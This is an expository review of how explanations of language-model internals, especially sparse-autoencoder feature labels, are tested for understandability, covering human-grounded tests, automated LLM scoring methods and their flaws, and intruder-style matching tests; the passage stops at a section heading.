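# Whether non-specialists can understand explanations of language-model internals, and how to test it

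## What is explained, to whom, and the three levels of testing

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes an output from it, such as the next word of a reply or the topic of an article. Engineers choose a training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers the output depends on, rather than writing the steps of the computation by hand. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those numbers do. Researchers present their results as explanations, which can take the form of a phrase attached to some part of the model, a diagram, a chart or a paragraph of ordinary English. They write most of these explanations for one another, but chatbot users, doctors, regulators and journalists might also want to rely on them, and few of these people have studied machine learning. Researchers can test whether such readers understand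 the explanations, but they seldom do.

### From text to features

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a small language model that sorts news articles into four topics: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. The model first splits an article into tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may become several. The model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, then passes the lists through a series of computing stages called layers. Each layer brings in information from other tokens and adds its result to the lists. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each topic and chooses the topic with the highest score. A chatbot works in much the same way, but it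 scores possible next tokens instead of topics.

People can't interpret 768 numbers just by reading them. It is simpler to take one unit (a "neuron") at a time and note which texts make its value large, but single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

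A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It turns an activation *z* into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, from which it rebuilds an approximation *ẑ* of the original. Training minimises the squared difference ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖². Kerrigan and colleagues gave their SAE 6,144 entries and allowed only eight of them to be above zero for any one token. (Other designs set no fixed limit and instead penalise the total size of the entries during training.) With so few entries available at a time, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for something that recurs in text. A person or another language model has to name each feature by looking at the tokens on which it is most active, because training does not supply its meaning.

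One feature in the news classifier was active on tokens in descriptions of sports statistics. A reader could be shown this feature in several forms. The simplest is a label, a short verbal description such as "statistics from a sporting event". SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built, also draws charts, including one that plots the probability the model assigns to each topic against the strength of the feature. For this feature, the probability of Sports is high throughout. A circuit diagram would show the feature as a box, with arrows from the parts of the model that influence it and to the answers it makes more or less likely. Some newer methods use a language model to describe a whole activation in prose instead of explaining individual features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls explanations in natural language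 "particularly accessible and understandable for human users", but only tests with readers can show whether they are.

### Truth, comprehension and use

People who write about explanations often treat three questions as one: whether the explanation is true of the model (which researchers call faithfulness), whether a reader understands it, and whether understanding it helps the reader do anything. The sports-statistics feature shows how easily the answers to these questions can differ.

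An explanation could consist of the SAE's own weights for this feature, which are 768 numbers and an offset. Anyone with a computer could use them to calculate how strongly an activation excites the feature. This explanation would be as faithful as possible, but no reader would learn from it that the feature has to do with sport. For some features there may be no better option, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a concept inside a network may not have a natural description in human terms.

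Non-specialists can understand the sentence "The model files articles under Sports because this feature is active," but the evidence for it is a correlation. Kerrigan and colleagues state that their method does not show whether a feature has a causal effect on the model's predictions. If the model still answered Sports after someone switched the feature off, the sentence would be false, even though it is easy to understand.

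A label can also fit a feature's strong responses but not its weak ones. Another feature in the same model responded most strongly to mentions of nuclear weapons, but its weaker responses seemed to concern international conflict in general. A feature for the Space Shuttle responded weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. SAEfarer shows the strongest examples by default, so a reader could learn the label from them, understand it fully, and still be wrong about the weak cases.

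*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a related distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In its example, a program that learns to imitate explanations written by people produces ones that sound right but may not describe the model. On this view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences can depend on it. Plausibility also differs from comprehension. Readers can be convinced by a sentence they have misread, and people often feel they understand things they do not, so a test of comprehension needs questions with right answers. *PatchLens* (2026), for instance, pairs a thirteen-item knowledge test with readers' ratings of their own understanding.

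An explanation can be accurate and understandable without being useful. Suppose a newspaper editor wants to catch the articles that the model misfiles. The label "statistics from a sporting event" may be accurate and the editor may understand it, but it will not help much, because the model correctly files most of the articles that activate this feature. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that researchers may identify an internal mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably.

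An explanation can also be useful to someone who does not understand it. SAEfarer can rank features by how often the model errs on the articles that activate them. The editor could catch mistakes by having every article that activates the top-ranked feature rechecked, without knowing what the feature represents. The sentence about why the model answers Sports would help a reader guess the model's answers even if it were false, since a correlation is enough for guessing. So testing how well readers predict a model with the help of an explanation does not establish whether the explanation is faithful.

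### Who the non-specialists are

Here, a non-specialist is anyone without training in machine-learning research. Non-specialists differ in what they need from an explanation. A chatbot user may want to know whether to believe a reply, while a doctor wants to compare a model's suggestion with a clinical judgement. A regulator may need to find out whether a product treats groups of people alike, and a journalist has to restate an explanation for others without making it false.

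Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that terms like "layperson" and "end user" are too coarse. Doctors and patients are both end users of a medical model, but they need different things from an explanation. Suresh and colleagues also reject a single scale from novice to expert. They classify knowledge as formal (what textbooks teach), instrumental (how to use the tools) or personal (what experience teaches), and also by whether it concerns machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the social setting. A sports editor with no formal knowledge of machine learning can tell a box score from a set of betting odds at a glance, and so may read the label of the sports feature more exactly than the researcher who wrote it. Clinicians who have worked with other medical technology already expect a model's output to be imperfect. An auditor may want as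 much detail as a developer does, without having the developer's training.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that background changes how people receive an explanation. In the study, 96 computer-science students on an AI course and 83 lay people with no knowledge of programming or AI watched videos of three robots taking identical actions to cross a field of rolling boulders. One robot gave a reason for each action, one only announced the action, and one displayed the unlabelled numbers its program used to choose the action. The third robot's display is the closest of the three to an explanation of internals. When participants ranked the robots on understandability, the students clearly preferred reasons to bare announcements, while the lay group showed no reliable preference between them (p = 0.187). Across all the rankings, students had about twice the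 odds of lay people of placing the robot with the numbers higher. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, the students more so.

These rankings record people's impressions of the explanations, so they cannot show which group understood more. They do show that a preference found among students does not necessarily hold for other people. The lay group was also narrow, consisting only of American adults aged 25 or under.

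Other work, on explanations of AI systems in general rather than their internals, suggests that non-specialists and experts check explanations differently. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), non-specialists treated explanations as a source of knowledge, though mostly an insufficient one, while experts compared them with what they already knew. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites a finding that people new to AI gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason. If this pattern holds for explanations of internals, a wrong label would do the most harm to non-specialists, who are least able to notice it.

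Little of the existing evidence comes from such readers. Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer on five PhD students who were already familiar with SAEs. The students gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is a good score, but the questionnaire doesn't measure understanding. Even these specialists sometimes found the displayed text snippets too short to work out what a feature represented.

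### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

The standard way to classify tests of explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They complained that much of the field judged interpretability by the rule "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in who takes part and what they do.

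In an application-level test (Doshi-Velez and Kim write "application-grounded"), the intended users do their real task with the explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, or students do homework with hints and then take an exam. The test measures the results of that work, such as errors found, facts discovered or discrimination reduced. If the full task takes too long, experts may do a shorter or partial version. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. For the news classifier, a newspaper's own editors might correct a day's misfiled articles with and without the feature's explanation. Such tests take up skilled people's time and are hard to design well, but they give strong evidence because they measure performance on the task the system is meant for. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect researchers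 who claim that a method helps in a particular application to run such a test, or at least an experiment on a closely related task.

A human-level test ("human-grounded") still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants can do it, so it costs less and can include many more people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it for general questions about what makes an explanation good, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure, because the experimenter can hold everything else constant. They suggest studying expertise this way too. A specialist may prefer a larger and more sophisticated explanation that confirms known facts, while a hospital ethicist may care only about whether decisions are ethical.

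The scheme treats lay participants mainly as affordable substitutes for experts. When the question is whether lay people understand an explanation, they are the right participants and only the task is artificial. When the explanation is meant for doctors or regulators, a test with lay participants differs from the real case in both the participants and the task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples of human-level tasks. One is a forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. A question about the sports feature might be, "Which better describes what this feature responds to, 'statistics from a sporting event' or 'numbers in news stories'?" The task is quick and needs no answer key, but it measures which explanation people prefer, and they may prefer the wrong one.

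In forward prediction, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. For example, they might be told, "This model has a feature that responds to sports statistics and is usually active when the model answers Sports," and then asked, "Which topic will the model give to an article that begins 'The club's shares rose 12 points after a record season'?" The right answer is whatever the model answers, even if the model is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intruder test as a form of this task. In that test, people try to spot a false item planted among a model's real outputs.

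A high score in forward prediction means little by itself. A good classifier is usually right, so a reader can do well by naming the correct topic and ignoring the explanation. Barez and colleagues therefore define the utility of an explanation as a difference:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If readers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without an explanation and 78% with it, only the eight-point difference can be credited to the explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows how to measure such a difference within one group. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output on new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. The study also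 took steps to prevent people from succeeding simply by guessing the true label. However, the design doesn't show how much a second look at the examples would help without explanations.

In counterfactual prediction, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, they might see that the model filed "Smith scored 31 points in the final" under Sports, and be asked what they would change to make it answer Business. The name now covers two different tasks. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) stays close to the original: participants alter one attribute of a case themselves, and succeed if the AI's prediction changes. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* and in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the experimenter makes the change and participants predict the model's output. Scores from the two versions are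 not comparable, because participants can predict an output correctly by luck, whereas finding a change that works takes some idea of what the model depends on.

A functional-level ("functionally-grounded") test uses a formal measure, or proxy metric, in place of people. This is the cheapest level of testing, and it doesn't need the approvals that experiments on people require. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once someone has validated the measure, or the class of models, with people. They say it may also suit a method that is not yet mature, or a case in which experiments on people would be unethical.

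The sparse autoencoder shows why the condition matters. Its sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once, is a proxy of this kind. Eight active features make a shorter explanation than eighty would, but that does not establish that a chatbot user understands any of the eight. To validate the proxy, researchers would have to score the same explanations with the formula and with readers, and check that the two scores rise and fall together. Those readers would have to be the intended audience, given how much students and lay people differed over the three robots. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) extends the caution to simplified tasks and people's own ratings, neither of which reliably predicts how an explanation will perform in real use.

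In practice most researchers never reach the stage of validation. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested people had taken part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people of any kind. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found application-level tests to be rare in research on language models. (They use "functionally-grounded" to mean faithful to the model, which is not what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant by it, so readers who move between the two works should take care.)

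The cost of testing with people explains much of this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes human judgement as the usual gold standard, but impractical for research that produces explanations automatically, because there are too many for people to check. Researchers often use a program to simulate the reader instead. Madsen and colleagues call this practice unfortunate because informing a human is harder than informing a simulated one and the results are too optimistic.

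## Scoring explanations with a language model instead of people

Language models now judge most feature labels by standing in for human readers. One model writes the label, another uses it to predict where the feature will be active, and the accuracy of the predictions becomes the label's score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as the main way to assess SAE features. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this is a functional-level test because a program rather than a person does the forward prediction.

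### Explain, then simulate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method at OpenAI. The researchers wanted to explain the individual neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, but there were far too many for people to inspect. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes the steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. GPT-4 received these texts with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 was then used as the "simulator". It received only the explanation and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token.

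OpenAI's summary of its own work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested whether neurons were active on all the texts that fit their explanations and on no others, and whether they had a causal role in how GPT-2 handled the concept described. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the explanations implied.

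Part of the problem was that the neurons responded to a mix of things. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons. It also introduced detection and fuzzing, two alternatives to simulation that need less compute.

### The three scores, worked by hand

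Paulo and colleagues show their scoring model sample labels, including "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Suppose a feature has this label, and the test text is "The Patriots tight end met his boss". The activations and predictions below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | The | Patriots | tight | end | met | his | boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
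| True activation (*a*) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator's prediction (*p*) | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows:

r = Σ(*a* − mean *a*)(*p* − mean *p*) / √[Σ(*a* − mean *a*)² × Σ(*p* − mean *p*)²]

The means are 2 and 3. The products in the numerator add up to 84, and the two sums of squares are 88 and 108, so r = 84/√(88 × 108) = 0.86. In a real test, the sums run over every token of several texts together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

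In detection, the scoring model receives the label and several whole texts, and says for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The sample label comes with five texts and an answer key. The right answer is yes for a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and for one about a tackle and a guard. It is no for a text about a defensive end, one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, and one about which videos can carry ads. A common way to mark the answers is balanced accuracy:

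balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active texts answered yes + share of inactive texts answered no)

A reader who takes "specifically the tight end position" literally will say yes only to Gronkowski, getting half of the active texts and all of the inactive ones right, for a score of 0.75. A reader who accepts any football position will get both active texts right but wrongly accept the defensive end, for a score of ½ × (1 + ⅔) = 0.83. Saying no every time scores 0.5, which is chance level, even though three of the five answers are correct. Neither natural reading of the label gets a perfect score, so the label fits its answer key only loosely, even though it was chosen as a sample to instruct the scorer.

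Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The scoring model receives texts with some tokens marked and classifies each text by whether all the marked tokens fit the label. For example, marks around "tight end" are correct, but marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence about offensive line coaches are incorrect.

The same label can get very different scores from the three methods. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as web addresses containing query parameters, which scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the model only had to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked words, whereas the simulator had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. That label identifies the right tokens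 but is too vague about which texts they activate the feature in.

### Test items that give the answer away

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well a simple rule could do on such tests without using the label or the words of the text. In the football example, a rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others has a correlation of 0.92 with the true activations, which is higher than the simulator's score when it was given the label.

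Real test sets have the same weakness as that contrived example. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, stores its GPT-2 examples as 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation. Chen found that 91.3% of the active examples for 500 randomly chosen features peaked on the middle token. The middle-token rule averaged 0.732 on simulation.

The number of marks in Neuronpedia's fuzzing items can reveal whether the feature is active in a text, because inactive texts tend to get more marks than active ones. A typical run has 20 active texts and five inactive ones. In each active text, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In each inactive text, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the active texts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which fall below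 the 30% threshold and so are not marked in the active texts.

Suppose four tokens in every active text have activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1. The program will mark two tokens in each active text and four in each inactive one. Anyone who noticed the difference could sort the items correctly without reading them. In the real GPT-2 runs, inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and active texts had 1.9.

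Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of marks on the inactive texts and answers yes for any text with a different number. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored runs, while the language models that had originally scored those runs reached 0.838. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the models were not given that number. A second rule, which does not need the number, answers yes for any text with fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in its run. Because Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, Chen preregistered it, writing down the rule and the planned analysis before testing it on 500 other GPT-2 features. It scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

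| Stored fuzzing runs | Marks on inactive texts | Counting rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 GPT-2 features | supplied | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| First 500 GPT-2 features | not supplied | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| 500 held-out GPT-2 features | supplied | 0.959 | 0.844 |
| 500 held-out GPT-2 features (preregistered) | not supplied | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| 12 features of Google's Gemma 2 | supplied | 0.981 | 0.794 |
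| 12 features of Google's Gemma 2 | not supplied | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The last comparison rests on only 27 runs, and the difference is too uncertain to count for either side.

These results don't show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that active and inactive texts carried the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scoring models, fell by only 0.001. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on the position of the marks. It accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, although those texts may have been harder.

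The finding concerns what a score can prove. If a rule that ignores the explanation does as well as the language model on the same items, the model's score is not, by itself, evidence that the explanation is any good. Chen therefore proposes two conditions, where S is the best score that any explanation-free rule, from a set chosen beforehand, achieves on those items:

score with the real explanation > S, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

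The shuffled explanation belongs to a different feature. Without this control, a scoring model could pass by using patterns in the texts unrelated to the label.

To see whether any scorer could pass, Chen built new simulation items for 49 GPT-2 features. Each feature had windows of 64 tokens, about half of them chosen at random and the rest placed so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The middle-token rule scored 0.003 on these items. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of generating text, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanation and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. These correlations are not comparable with the balanced accuracies in the table. Both models evidently predicted activations better with the real explanations, but even Jev's correlation of 0.331 accounts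 for only about a tenth of the variation in activations.

Chen's study does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. A flaw in the items that raises every score by about the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Jev's rankings of the 49 features on Neuronpedia's windows and on the new ones were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.732), and the preregistered criterion for harm was not met. This is weak reassurance, because the criterion also detected no harm in any of 200 trials when Chen planted a middle-token cue in half of the features. The planted cue hardly changed the order, so it is still unknown how well the test would detect a real reordering.

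### High scores for random features, and rankings that do not last

Other researchers have changed what the labels describe without changing the test items. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of language models with random numbers, so the resulting networks had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on these networks' activations, had a language model label the features, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the random and trained versions overlapped in the largest model they tried, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart in smaller models.

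Labels for a random network's features seem to score well because the network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "return", and the label "the word 'return'" will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving each occurrence of a word its own random numbers, scores fell almost to chance. Features from the random networks also tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from the trained network became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The high scores were correct in that the labels fitted their features, but those features had nothing to do with anything a model had learned.

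Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE instead. Each feature in an SAE has a direction, the pattern of numbers it contributes when the SAE rebuilds an activation. The researchers set these directions at random and kept them close to their starting values during training. The resulting features scored 0.87 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for features from an ordinary SAE.

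This result is less damning than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point and leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues instead set the part of the SAE that determines which texts activate each feature to random values and froze it, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, an untrained SAE had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one. The scores can therefore reveal the crudest failures. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict on SAEs.

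The third problem is that the scores depend on settings that shouldn't affect them. Van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly scored features from two language models, changing one setting at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the label, or the wording of the label. They compared the effects of these settings with the effect of the SAE's design, because many studies use the scores to compare designs. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The largest share they found for design was 11%, in a case where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%.

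Averages hid most of this. The mean detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, while individual features rose and fell. van der Ben and colleagues measured the stability of individual scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

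Detection was the steadiest of the scores tested, but repeated random draws gave values of only 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in the next about as much as expected by chance. Some changes between text collections are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should look different on Wikipedia, but this does not explain differences between two random draws from the same collection. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features to show to the public may therefore be picking features that scored well by chance.

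The study used one scoring model and one layer of each network, with at most 267 features per condition, so the percentages are rough. Its design also could not have revealed the flaw in the fuzzing items because, as Chen points out, a cue present under every setting adds no variation.

### The case for automatic scores

Despite these faults, automatic scoring can check far more labels than people can. Checking 100,000 labels on 100 texts each takes ten million judgements, which would take people almost 14,000 hours at five seconds per judgement. Paulo and colleagues estimated that the same job with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the model predicts all the tokens of a text at once, and $18,700 if it predicts them one by one. At these prices, researchers can score every label, discard the worst, and have people check the rest.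 The scores are good enough for this rough sorting, since random explanations had a median score of only 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing.

Automatic scores are also repeatable in a way that human ratings are not. Chen could check Neuronpedia's scores because the site stored the verdict on each item and the program that built the items was public. Chen reran that program on all 2,030 stored runs in the study and reproduced the order of the items in every one. But repeatability is limited when a company controls the model. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, so Chen had to substitute another model in one of the tests.

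The best argument for a proxy metric is that it agrees with people's judgments, and there is some evidence that these scores do. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 texts, on a four-point scale that ran from being unrelated to the text to describing the activation of its tokens. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Two scores that take less compute had much lower correlations, 0.34 and 0.32. Bills and colleagues had earlier worried that GPT-4 might write explanations that helped the simulator in ways no person could follow. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked this and found that people preferred the explanations that scored well.

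Fuzzing agrees best with people, although van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every setting they varied. Both results could hold if the 81 explanations ranged from very good to very bad, because a noisy score could still put them in roughly the right order but would misorder features of similar quality. Fuzzing would then be acceptable for discarding bad labels but unsuitable for choosing the best ones. Van der Ben and colleagues want to keep automatic scoring, which they consider the most scalable approach available, and ask researchers to repeat the random draw and report how much the scores vary.

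The human ratings are also limited, because raters did not have to show that they understood an explanation, for example by using it to predict something. They judged how well it fitted a text in front of them.

### What a sound score would show about a lay reader

If researchers fixed all of these problems, so that scores beat every rule that ignores the explanation, stayed the same from one draw to the next, and were given to labels for features the model had really learned, a high score would show that the label contains enough information for a language model to tell where the feature is active. A label with a low score would probably not help a lay person either, since it was no use to a model with an enormous vocabulary, though the simulators of 2023 still did worse than people at the same task. It is harder to infer from a high score whether a lay person could use the label.

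The most obvious problem is vocabulary, because the scoring has no penalty for technical language. The label about web addresses that scored 0.97 on fuzzing mentions "query parameters", a term that many people who use web addresses every day have never come across. Another high-scoring label refers to third-person singular feminine pronouns. Paulo and colleagues even instruct the scoring model to act as "an intelligent and meticulous linguistics researcher". The scoring also has no penalty for length, although the same researchers believe that shorter explanations are generally more useful.

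The stability tests provide indirect evidence on this point. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the labels, detection scores for individual features hardly changed, with ICCs of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models. This stability is useful for measuring features, because the score should depend on a label's meaning and not on its phrasing. But phrasing matters a great deal to lay readers, and a score that is insensitive to it can't be used to distinguish a plain label from an obscure one with the same meaning.

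Readers may also assume a label covers more than its scoring has tested. For example, the label "harmful requests" suggests that the feature is active on all harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a feature was active, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with automatic scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor matches between the new texts and the real examples did not explain these failures, since human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

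A feature can miss so much and still score well because researchers usually choose the inactive texts at random, and a random text seldom contains a harmful request. The test therefore rarely includes texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Most high-scoring features did respond reliably, but a lay reader can't identify the 6% that didn't.

A label may also suggest what the feature makes the model do, and the three scores do not test that either. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and pushes the model towards words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the input would mention business. To test such labels, they strengthened a feature while the model was writing, then asked a second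 language model to use the label to pick out the resulting text from two others. With input-based labels for one set of Gemma 2 features, the second model chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the feature's effect on the output raised this to about 55%, and labels that combined both did better still.

One remedy for vague labels is to write them in a stricter language with fixed meanings. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* discusses this option and its drawback in a passage that Atkinson and Feucht quote: "we are conceding that model explanations actually require specialized training to interpret". Stricter labels might well raise the automatic scores, since a language model can follow a technical definition. Only a test with people, such as asking them to match labels to texts, would show whether lay readers could still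 understand the labels.

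## Asking people to match a label to the right text

Matching tests with people are older than today's language models. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced one for topic models, which go through a large collection of documents and produce topics, groups of words that tend to occur together. The researchers showed people six words at a time and asked them to pick the intruder. Five of the words were among the most probable in one topic, and the intruder was improbable in that topic but common in another. In the set *goal, referee, striker, league, penalty, mortgage*, the intruder is clearly *mortgage*. If a topic means nothing to people, they can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

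Researchers had usually judged topic models by the probability they give to documents they have not seen. Chang and colleagues found that models that did better on this measure did not reliably have topics that were clearer to people, and in some cases people found the intruder less often. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between standard measures and human understanding for SAEs trained on image models. Measures such as how few features an SAE uses at once and how accurately it rebuilds activations did not correlate with one another or with a simulation score that the researchers had validated in a user survey.

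### Finding the intruder without a label

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to SAE features. They left out the written label because even a clear feature can get a low-scoring label if the model writing it describes the feature poorly. They define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words.

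Each question had five 32-token passages. Four activated the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. The program marked the tokens where the feature was active, and marked about as many tokens at random in the intruder. The four active passages came from the same tenth of the feature's range, so some questions showed only strong responses and others only weak ones. A person who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

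Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the test themselves. They typically answered 10 to 20 questions on each of 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest responses. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Some of those right answers must have been lucky. If a participant either recognises the intruder or guesses at random, the share of questions on which they recognise it is

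k = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For a score of 0.65 and a chance level of 0.20, k is 0.56. On this simple model, two specialists could see what the passages had in common for a little over half of the questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 50 questions per feature and ranked the features much as the humans had (rank correlation 0.85). The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a 0.64 correlation with the human ones. Scores that depend on a written label matched the human intruder scores less closely than Claude's did, with correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. The humans tended to do better than Claude, which Paulo and Belrose consider good news because it suggests that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see.

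The agreement holds for two people who study features professionally. They know that a feature may respond to a punctuation mark or half a word, and would probably look for such things sooner than a lay person would. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other. These figures are rough because each feature in that comparison had only three to five questions. We don't know whether Claude's scores would track those of lay readers.

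The markers may also have helped participants find the intruder. For a feature about legal duties, they might fall on "must", "shall", "liable" and "owed" in the active passages and on "of" in the intruder. A participant could pick the intruder because its marked word looks arbitrary, without noticing that the other passages concern the law.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four passages came from the strongest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the score should have been close to the 20% expected from guessing.

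### Choosing between two texts

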